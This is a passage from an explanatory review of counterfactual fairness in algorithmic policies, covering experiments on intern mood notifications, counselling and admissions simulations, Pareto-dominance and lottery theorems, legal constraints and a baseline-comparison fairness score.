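Zhang and colleagues repeated both exercises with the Intern Health Study, which followed 1,565 US medical interns for 26 weeks. Each week, the system either sent an intern a phone notification or did not. The inputs were steps, sleep and mood. The reward was the following week's mood, and the sensitive attribute was sex.

| Policy | Real records: discordance | Value | Generated records: discordance | Value |
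|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 0.14 | 70.02 | 0.310 | 68.836 |
| Unaware | 0.07 | 69.97 | 0.096 | 68.844 |
| Additive method | 0.05 | 69.96 | 0.015 | 68.818 |
| Rank method | 0.06 | 69.96 | 0.039 | 68.811 |
| Random | 0.00 | 69.74 | 0.000 | 68.487 |

On the real records, the fair policies are nearly indistinguishable. The generated records provide the best evidence in either paper for the causal rule. The additive method lowers discordance by 84 per cent compared with unawareness and the rank method by 59 per cent, while each gives up less than a tenth of the unaware policy's advantage over random choice. The additive method does better than the newer rank method, although it needs the stronger assumption. It only has to estimate averages, which takes less data than estimating the value at every rank.

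### Simulations that vary the attribute's influence

Both teams also ran simulations from equations that they wrote themselves. One set of equations appears in both papers, apart from some noise in the reward. It has a single input X, a yes-or-no action and a number δ that sets how strongly the attribute affects everything else. The immediate gain from taking the action is

0.5 + 0.7X − δZ.

With δ = 1, the action raises the reward by 0.5 for someone in group 0 with X = 0 and lowers it by 0.5 for someone in group 1 with the same X. The best immediate decision therefore depends on the attribute, which is the condition for unawareness to lose reward.

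The attribute also changes X, and this effect builds up over time. If everyone always received the action, the average X would settle at −1.4 in group 0 and 2.5 in group 1. At those values, the action lowers the immediate reward by 0.48 in group 0 and raises it by 1.25 in group 1. An unaware policy can exploit this difference without seeing Z because X usually reveals the group. A counterfactually fair policy cannot exploit it because it has to choose the same action for a person under either value of Z.

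The results fit this explanation. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the unrestricted policy earned the most reward, and the unaware policy earned more than either causal method. The unrestricted policy also earned the most in the tests by Wang and colleagues, who included an "oracle" policy that received the true counterfactual inputs and rewards instead of estimates. The oracle policy had zero discordance but still earned less than the unrestricted policy, which shows that the rule itself lowers reward here, even without estimation errors.

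When Wang and colleagues raised δ from 0 to 2, the discordance of the unrestricted and unaware policies rose, while that of the additive method stayed low. Zhang and colleagues found the rank method similarly stable.

The older simulations probably handicap the unaware policy, because the policy that generated their training records took the action for about 20 per cent of group 0 and 80 per cent of group 1. If the unaware policy learned from records without Z, as its description suggests, its training would have mixed the effect of the action with the effect of belonging to group 1, the same error the analyst made in the earlier example of 200 patients. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by generating their training records with random actions, so their comparison of rewards is more reliable.

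More data made the causal policies fairer. In the shared simulation, the rank method's discordance was 0.037 with 100 people and 0.011 with 1,000. In a second simulation, where the effects of background factors on the inputs were not additive, the rank method's discordance was 0.044 with 500 people and 0.038 with 1,000. The additive method was less fair than the rank method in that simulation, got lower reward and varied more from run to run. With 20 inputs instead of one or two, the rank method needed more people to reach low discordance.

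Zhang and colleagues also tested some of the method's weak points. Errors in the counterfactuals can carry over from one week to the next, but discordance fell slightly as the team lengthened the records from 10 decisions to 100, perhaps because longer records supplied more training data. The team also broke the assumptions that each input has one background factor and always rises with it. Discordance stayed at about 0.1 or below in two of the four simulations and rose gradually in the other two. These tests cover only the violations the team built in, but they suggest that moderate violations do not necessarily ruin the method.

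The newer paper also measures the action gap in simulation, averaged over time. The rank method had the smallest gap of any policy except random choice. This is expected because the simulations give both groups the same distribution of background factors. The result might not hold for real patients.

### An earlier experiment on infant care

Madras, Creager and colleagues (2019) ran a similar-sounding comparison earlier, in *Fairness through Causal Awareness*, but it tests something else. They used records from the Infant Health and Development Program (IHDP), which offered intensive child care and home visits to premature babies with low birth weight. The sensitive attribute was the mother's race. They generated the treatments and outcomes, so they knew which treatment was best for each child, and they hid birth weight from the models.

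They measured regret, the average outcome lost by not choosing the best treatment for every child. A causal model that treated race as a common cause of past treatments and outcomes had a regret of 0.19. One that treated race as just another input had a regret of 0.21, and two ordinary prediction models had 0.31 and 0.37. After the team removed the two inputs most closely related to birth weight, the causal models' regret rose to 0.55 and 0.59. The first causal model also came slightly closer to choosing the best treatment equally often for both groups.

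Madras and colleagues call the second model "unaware", but all the models receive the mother's race, so the experiment does not measure the loss from leaving race out. The results do support using the sensitive attribute to learn from biased records, and they suggest that modelling hidden causes matters more than the exact role given to race. Madras and colleagues also propose assessing everyone as if they had the same attribute value, which would make the policy counterfactually fair, but they do not test this.

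### How far to trust the discordance figures

Discordance has to be estimated in real records, and each team estimates it in a way that resembles its own fairness method. Wang and colleagues' generative model assumes additive noise, as their method does, and Zhang and colleagues matched ranks with the same type of linear model that their method uses. For PowerED, Zhang and colleagues fitted the measuring model to all 207 patients, including those in the training and test sets. For the interns, they fitted it to a separate 40 per cent of participants, which is a better check but still assumes that people keep their rank.

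A fairness measure can miss unfairness if it shares a wrong assumption with the policy. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that group 1 reports half the pain its members feel, and that both the policy and the measure correct for this by adding three points. A patient in group 1 who feels pain of 10 reports 5 and gets a corrected score of 8. If live calls go to patients with a corrected score of at least 9, this patient doesn't get one. In group 0, the same patient would have reported 10 and got a call. But the measure's correction puts the group 0 report at 8, which is also too low for a call, so the measure shows no discordance.

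The two papers give an idea of how much the measurement matters. For education, the additive method scored 0.06 in the original analysis and 0.14 in the later analysis of the same trial. The analyses also differed in other ways, but this gap is larger than any difference either team found between the unaware and causal policies on the trial's real records. Comparing both policies under several measuring models would be more informative for ranking the two rules than another run under one.

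Discordance can also be high when two calls have almost the same expected reward, because a small change in a patient's inputs can then switch the decision without affecting the patient much. This may be why the rank method's discordance was about 0.10 in the rebuilt trial but 0.011 in the shared simulation, with 1,000 people in both cases. A designer might reduce it by choosing a default call whenever the estimates are nearly tied. A discordance of zero for random choice assumes that the patient keeps the same draw when the attribute changes, since two independent draws from three kinds of call would differ two thirds of the time.

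Discordance also does not show which group gains. Wang and colleagues address this in a supplementary chart, where the unrestricted policy favours younger, better-educated, non-Hispanic and male patients, and their method reduces the imbalance. Neither team reports the average reward of each group, even in the simulations, where calculating it would not require counterfactuals. These experiments do not show whether either rule would bring the risk of opioid misuse in a higher-risk group closer to everyone else's.

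## Whether causal constraints leave every group worse off

In the counselling and intern trials, counterfactual fairness reduced reward only slightly. But Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that, in a wide class of problems, every policy that satisfies a causal rule is strongly Pareto dominated, meaning there is another policy with the same budget that every stakeholder prefers. Plain Pareto dominance requires only that the alternative be at least as good for everyone and better for someone. A policy that no other policy dominates is efficient, and the efficient policies form the Pareto frontier.

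The stakeholders in this argument are the people who judge the policy, such as members of an admissions committee, not the groups who apply. A college with a fixed number of places cannot give more of them to both groups. The theorem therefore shows that causal rules give the committee less of everything it wants, not that they leave every group worse off.

### An admissions committee with two goals

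Nilforoshan and colleagues simulate 100,000 applicants from three equations:

O = 1 − Z + U₁,
M = O + U₂,
X = 50 + 4O + 4M + O × M + 7U₃.

O stands for educational opportunities, M for preparation and X for the test score. The background factors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A third of applicants belong to group 1, which has had fewer opportunities. The committee wants to admit more applicants from this group. The average score is 60 in group 0 and 51 in group 1. The committee sees only Z and X, and it can admit half of the applicants.

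An admitted applicant graduates with probability 1/(1 + exp(−M)). The same formula applies to a rejected applicant, who may attend another college, but with M − ½ in place of M. An applicant with M = 0 therefore has a 50 per cent chance of graduating if admitted and a 38 per cent chance if rejected.

Let r(x, z) be the chance that an applicant with score x from group z graduates if admitted. The value of admitting that applicant is

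u(x, z) = r(x, z) + λz,

where λ, which is never negative, measures how much a stakeholder values diversity. With λ = 0.25, an applicant from group 1 with a 50 per cent chance of graduating counts as much as one from group 0 with a 75 per cent chance.

Committee members with different values of λ still agree about applicants from the same group. Suppose a policy admits someone from group 1 who has a 50 per cent chance of graduating and rejects someone else from group 1 who has a 70 per cent chance. Swapping the two adds 0.2 expected graduates and leaves the number admitted from each group unchanged, so every member approves. An efficient policy leaves no such swap to make, so in each group it admits everyone above some cutoff on r and nobody below it.

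The cutoffs can differ between groups. A member with λ = 0.25 who sets a cutoff of 65 per cent for group 0 will set one of 40 per cent for group 1. A higher cutoff for group 1 than for group 0 would be inefficient, because moving a place from group 0 to group 1 would then increase both the number of graduates and diversity.

In the simulation, the committee's best policy under counterfactual fairness was a lottery that gave every applicant a 50% chance of admission. The table compares the lottery with two other policies, using approximate figures calculated from the model's equations. The last column includes only degrees that students would not have earned if rejected.

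| Policy | Admitted from group 1 | Graduates among those admitted | Degrees gained through admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 16,700 | 31,000 | 4,300 |
| Top-scoring half of each group | 16,700 | 38,000 | 3,900 |
| One score cutoff for everyone | 10,000 | 39,000 | 3,900 |

Admitting the top half of each group gives group 1 as many places as the lottery does and produces about 7,000 more graduates. The college could then move some places from group 0 to group 1 and still have more graduates than under the lottery, as well as more students from group 1.

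Policies that satisfied three other causal rules did better than those that satisfied counterfactual fairness, but they also fell short of the frontier. The original simulation shows only the best policy for each rule at λ = 0.25. In an expanded version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) repeat the simulation with a million applicants and places for a quarter of them. They map every policy that satisfies each rule, and none of the five sets reaches the frontier.

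### The dominance theorem

The general theorem has four conditions and covers path-specific fairness, which requires that changing Z along the forbidden paths not change the average chance of admission among people who share a summary W.

- Stakeholders agree on whether admitting a given person has positive value, and they rank people within each group in the same order.
- Utilities are spread out, so that no sizeable set of people has exactly the same one. The utilities that people would have after switching groups must also vary with some independence from their actual ones.
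- Each group can include people worth admitting.
- W takes a finite number of values, and at least two of them can occur in every group.

For almost every distribution that meets these conditions, every policy that satisfies path-specific fairness is strongly Pareto dominated.

"Almost every" has a technical meaning. If people come in m types, a population can be described by m shares that add up to 1, so each possible population is a point in the space of such shares. The exceptions to the theorem take up no volume in that space, just as a line takes up no area, so a population picked at random has zero probability of being an exception. Nilforoshan and colleagues use a generalization of this idea, called prevalence, for inputs that can take infinitely many values.

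Exceptions of this kind can still be plausible. Populations in which the attribute has no effect on the score also take up no volume, but a researcher may have good reason to think a real population is one of them. The theorem does not quantify how much better the alternative policy is.

The proof compares the number of cutoffs with the number of requirements they must meet. An efficient policy has one cutoff for each of the two groups. Because the policy must fill exactly the available places, one cutoff determines the other. A fairness rule with a single requirement would then fix both. An efficient policy can meet a rule with more requirements only by coincidence.

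Nilforoshan and colleagues illustrate this with counterfactual equalized odds, which the theorem also covers. This rule requires equal admission rates across groups among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not.

1. Choose the two cutoffs that fill the places and equalize the rates among would-be graduates. For almost every population, at most one efficient policy does both.
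2. Alter the population slightly by moving some of the people who would not graduate from one side of a cutoff to the other, in such a way that the candidate policy stays the same. If their admission rates were equal before, they usually no longer are.
3. Since almost any small change of this kind breaks the second requirement, the populations in which it holds take up no volume.

Path-specific fairness fails in a similar way because it imposes a separate requirement for each value of W. The failure depends on the number of requirements, not on whether the rule is causal. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove the same result for ordinary, non-causal equalized odds. Corbett-Davies and colleagues observe that demographic parity, by contrast, adds only one requirement, so an efficient policy can sometimes satisfy it.

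Corbett-Davies and colleagues also point out that the theorem's conditions cannot hold when W is everything the policy knows about a person. That information includes the person's group, so no value of W can occur in both groups. Counterfactual fairness conditions on all of this information, and the argument against it uses a separate theorem.

### When fairness requires a lottery

The separate theorem applies when a person's score could have taken any value had they belonged to the other group. Suppose a score can be low, middle or high.

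1. Find the kind of applicant with the highest chance of admission. Say that it is someone from group 0 with a high score, whose chance is 90 per cent.
2. Switch this applicant to group 1. The score might now be low, middle or high, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Counterfactual fairness requires the average chance of admission over these possibilities to be 90 per cent too.
3. Nobody has a chance above 90 per cent, so the average can reach 90 only if all three kinds of applicant in group 1 have a chance of exactly 90. If low scorers had a chance of 60 per cent, the average would be 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 90 = 84.
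4. Switch any other applicant from group 0 to group 1. Every score they might have there carries a 90 per cent chance, so their own chance must be 90 per cent as well.

Everyone therefore has the same chance of admission, which is at most 50 per cent because the college has places for half of the applicants. If the committee also knows applicants' ages, and race does not affect age, the same argument applies separately at each age. The college may then favour some ages over others, but it must still ignore scores.

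### How far the lottery result reaches

The argument fails if switching groups changes every applicant's score by the same amount, as in the clinic's Case A. Each applicant then has only one possible counterfactual score, and group cutoffs that differ by that amount satisfy counterfactual fairness. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such effects to be rare because race probably affects scores in complex ways.

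Their own simulation is close to this exception. Moving an applicant from group 1 to group 0 adds one to both O and M, which raises the score by 9 + O + M. This gain differs between applicants with the same score only because the score equation includes the product O × M. Without that term, everyone would gain 8 points, and admitting the top half of each group would be counterfactually fair. That policy is also efficient, since it is the best choice for a committee member with a suitable λ. Whether the rule leads to a lottery or to a policy on the frontier therefore depends on one term in an equation that no one can observe directly.

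The fair policies in the counselling trial avoid the lottery in the same way. The additive and rank methods both give each patient one counterfactual pain score, so a policy can respond to pain and still count as fair. If patients with the same history would really have had varied scores in the other group, those policies are only approximately fair.

Approximate fairness may be enough, though. Suppose scores are either low or high, and switching groups would leave 99 per cent of applicants with the same score. Exact fairness still requires a lottery, because the remaining 1 per cent could have either score. But a college that admitted all high scorers and no low scorers would break the rule by one percentage point, because switching groups would lower a high scorer's chance of admission from 100 to 99 per cent. Corbett-Davies and colleagues write that the spirit of their critique extends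 to approximate rules, but this college would not need a lottery if the rule allowed a one-point difference.

The result is also weaker for a path-specific rule, which forbids only some routes. In the simulation, the rule forbids race from affecting the test score through opportunities, but the committee may still consider race directly. By the paper's definition, the switch then changes the applicant's score but not the race that the committee sees. The four-step argument therefore establishes equal chances only within each group, and one group's chance can be higher than the other's. Nilforoshan and colleagues conclude that everyone must have the same chance, which follows only if the committee sees the switched race as well. Better policies exist in both cases, because separate lotteries for each group still ignore scores.

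Finally, the lottery result does not apply when W omits some of what the policy knows. A rise in one applicant's chance can then offset a fall in the chance of another applicant with the same W. The dominance theorem usually applies instead, but not when the rule concerns only an average over the whole population, because W then has a single value. One of the limits that Nabi and colleagues impose is such a rule. It requires the average direct effect on the action to be zero, and by the counting argument, an efficient policy could satisfy it.

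### Whether an unaware policy is dominated too

The dominance theorem does not show whether unaware policies are efficient, because its second condition fails for them. Unawareness rules out only the direct path from Z to the decision, so switching Z changes a person's label but not their score, and the person's two utilities then depend on the same score. The result about cutoffs is more useful here.

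If higher scores mean better chances of graduating, a single score cutoff for everyone amounts to a separate cutoff on r in each group. In the admissions model, group 1 applicants at the cutoff have a slightly lower chance of graduating than group 0 applicants with the same score. A committee member who values diversity a little would choose exactly this policy, so it is efficient.

The answer changes if group 1 has a higher chance of graduating at the same score. Suppose applicants at the cutoff have a 60 per cent chance of graduating in group 0 and a 70 per cent chance in group 1. Giving a place to someone just below the cutoff in group 1 instead of someone just above it in group 0 then increases both the expected number of graduates and diversity, so the unaware policy is dominated.

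With several inputs, an unaware policy can also rank people within a group in the wrong order. Suppose two applicants are in group 1, one from the north with a 60 per cent chance of graduating and one from the south with a 58 per cent chance. People in group 0 with the same inputs have an 80 per cent chance in either place. If group 1 makes up 80 per cent of such applicants in the north and 20 per cent in the south, the average chance across both groups is 64 per cent in the north and 75.6 per cent in the south. The unaware policy therefore ranks the southern applicant higher, although every committee member would prefer the northern one.

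In medical screening, an unaware policy can leave both groups worse off. Corbett-Davies and colleagues use survey data on about 15,000 US adults to estimate the risk of diabetes from age and body mass index. With a screening threshold of 1.5 per cent, leaving out race in effect lowers the threshold to about 1 per cent for white patients and raises it to about 3 per cent for Asian patients. Some white patients then undergo a test whose burdens outweigh its benefits for them, and some Asian patients miss a test that would be worthwhile.

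Testing one person doesn't prevent anyone else from being tested, so a policy that used race would be better for both groups. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that no unaware policy maximizes utility in this setting if the attribute adds information at every level of estimated risk and many people have risks close to the threshold. The loss from leaving out race may still be small, as Coots and colleagues found for three other diseases.

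### Whose preferences count

The admissions results depend on what the committee values. The utility counts every admitted student who graduates, including those who would have graduated elsewhere. If the committee instead wanted to increase the number of people with degrees, the lottery would beat admitting the top half of each group by about 400 degrees (last column of the table), because strong applicants usually graduate wherever they go. The lottery is still not efficient by this measure, since the committee could do better by choosing the applicants whom admission helps most, but the policy that dominates it would no longer be admitting the top half of each group.

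The theorem also requires stakeholders to rank people within a group in the same order. If one committee member cares about graduation and another about musical talent, a swap that pleases the first may displease the second. More policies then count as efficient, and a fair policy may be among them. Corbett-Davies and colleagues allow the committee to combine several qualities in one academic index, but the members would first have to agree on the weights. The 2023 paper extends the result to members whose preferences depend in any way on total academic strength and total diversity, provided they prefer more of both. It is an open problem whether the result holds in general when utility depends on both a person's inputs and the eventual outcome.

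Efficient policies can look quite different when fairness is itself one of the goals. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) studies the trade-off between a decision maker's performance and a single fairness score. It proves that the best policies again use a separate cutoff for each group, but some of them select the people below the cutoff. Such a policy passes over a group's strongest candidates, which no member of the admissions committee would accept, so a policy can be on the frontier between performance and fairness but far from the committee's frontier.

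### Replies from fairness to individuals and from the law

A defender of causal rules can accept the theorems but reject the conclusion, on the grounds that an applicant has a claim not to be rejected because of race, whatever this does to the college's totals. Such a person would not prefer the dominating policy, so "every stakeholder" covers only people who judge policies by their totals. Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept that a person might favour a fair process on principle, or because it builds trust, which improves later results. They reply that the ethical case for the formal rules has often not been stated clearly.

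Their reply is strong against the lottery. Critics usually complain that test scores reflect unequal coaching as well as ability, which is a reason to correct the scores but not to ignore them. The reply is weaker against a rule that allows some correction, such as cutoffs a fixed number of points apart. An applicant from the disadvantaged group could say that a score at their group's lower cutoff reflects the same ability as a score at the other group's higher cutoff, and the theorems give no reason to reject that claim.

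The law may also rule out the better alternative. In *SFFA v. Harvard* (2023), the US Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions, though they may consider what applicants write about how race affected their lives. US credit rules similarly prevent lenders from setting cutoffs by race or sex. In the theorems, "feasible" means only that a policy stays within its budget, so a dominating policy can be illegal for the college to use.

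With separate cutoffs unavailable, the obvious alternative to the lottery is one score cutoff for everyone, which produces about 8,000 more graduates but admits about 7,000 fewer people from group 1. A member who cares enough about diversity would therefore prefer the lottery. The law also limits counterfactual fairness, because correcting an applicant's score requires knowing the applicant's group. *Fair Policy Targeting* (2020), an early version of Viviano and Bradic's paper, handles legal limits by first removing forbidden policies, then choosing among the efficient ones that remain.

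### Comparing a policy with a baseline

Enouen, Sun and Liu (2023), in *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms*, respond by asking instead whether a policy makes the gap between groups worse than under a baseline, such as a world in which the college admits nobody. For both the new policy and the baseline, they divide the lower group average by the higher one. Their "no-worse-off" score is the new policy's ratio divided by the baseline's, capped at 100 per cent. If the ratio is 0.80 under the baseline and 0.72 under the new policy, the score is 90 per cent.

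The measure compares the effects of two policies, and an organization can estimate those effects by assigning the action at random. It doesn't require a causal graph or counterfactuals about race. One of the team's datasets comes from a blood bank that texted invitations to some of 60,000 potential donors. When the team varied the cutoffs for men and women, many combinations had similar economic value, but none achieved both equal invitation rates and equal results among those invited.

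In the admissions simulation, a range of efficient policies has a perfect no-worse-off score among rejected applicants. Only one efficient policy admits both groups at equal rates, and none achieves predictive parity. Causal fairness and efficiency are therefore compatible if "causal" refers to the effect of the decision rather than of race.

This compatibility arises because the score sets a weaker requirement. The baseline may itself be unjust, and the score does not penalise gaps already present in it. Because the score is a ratio, it can also be perfect when both groups do worse: if average results fall from 60 and 48 to 50 and 40, the ratio stays at 0.8 and the score is 100 per cent. Enouen and colleagues acknowledge that the measure gives no guarantee to individuals and depends on who counts as part of the population. A population of rejected applicants, for example, excludes people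 who never applied.
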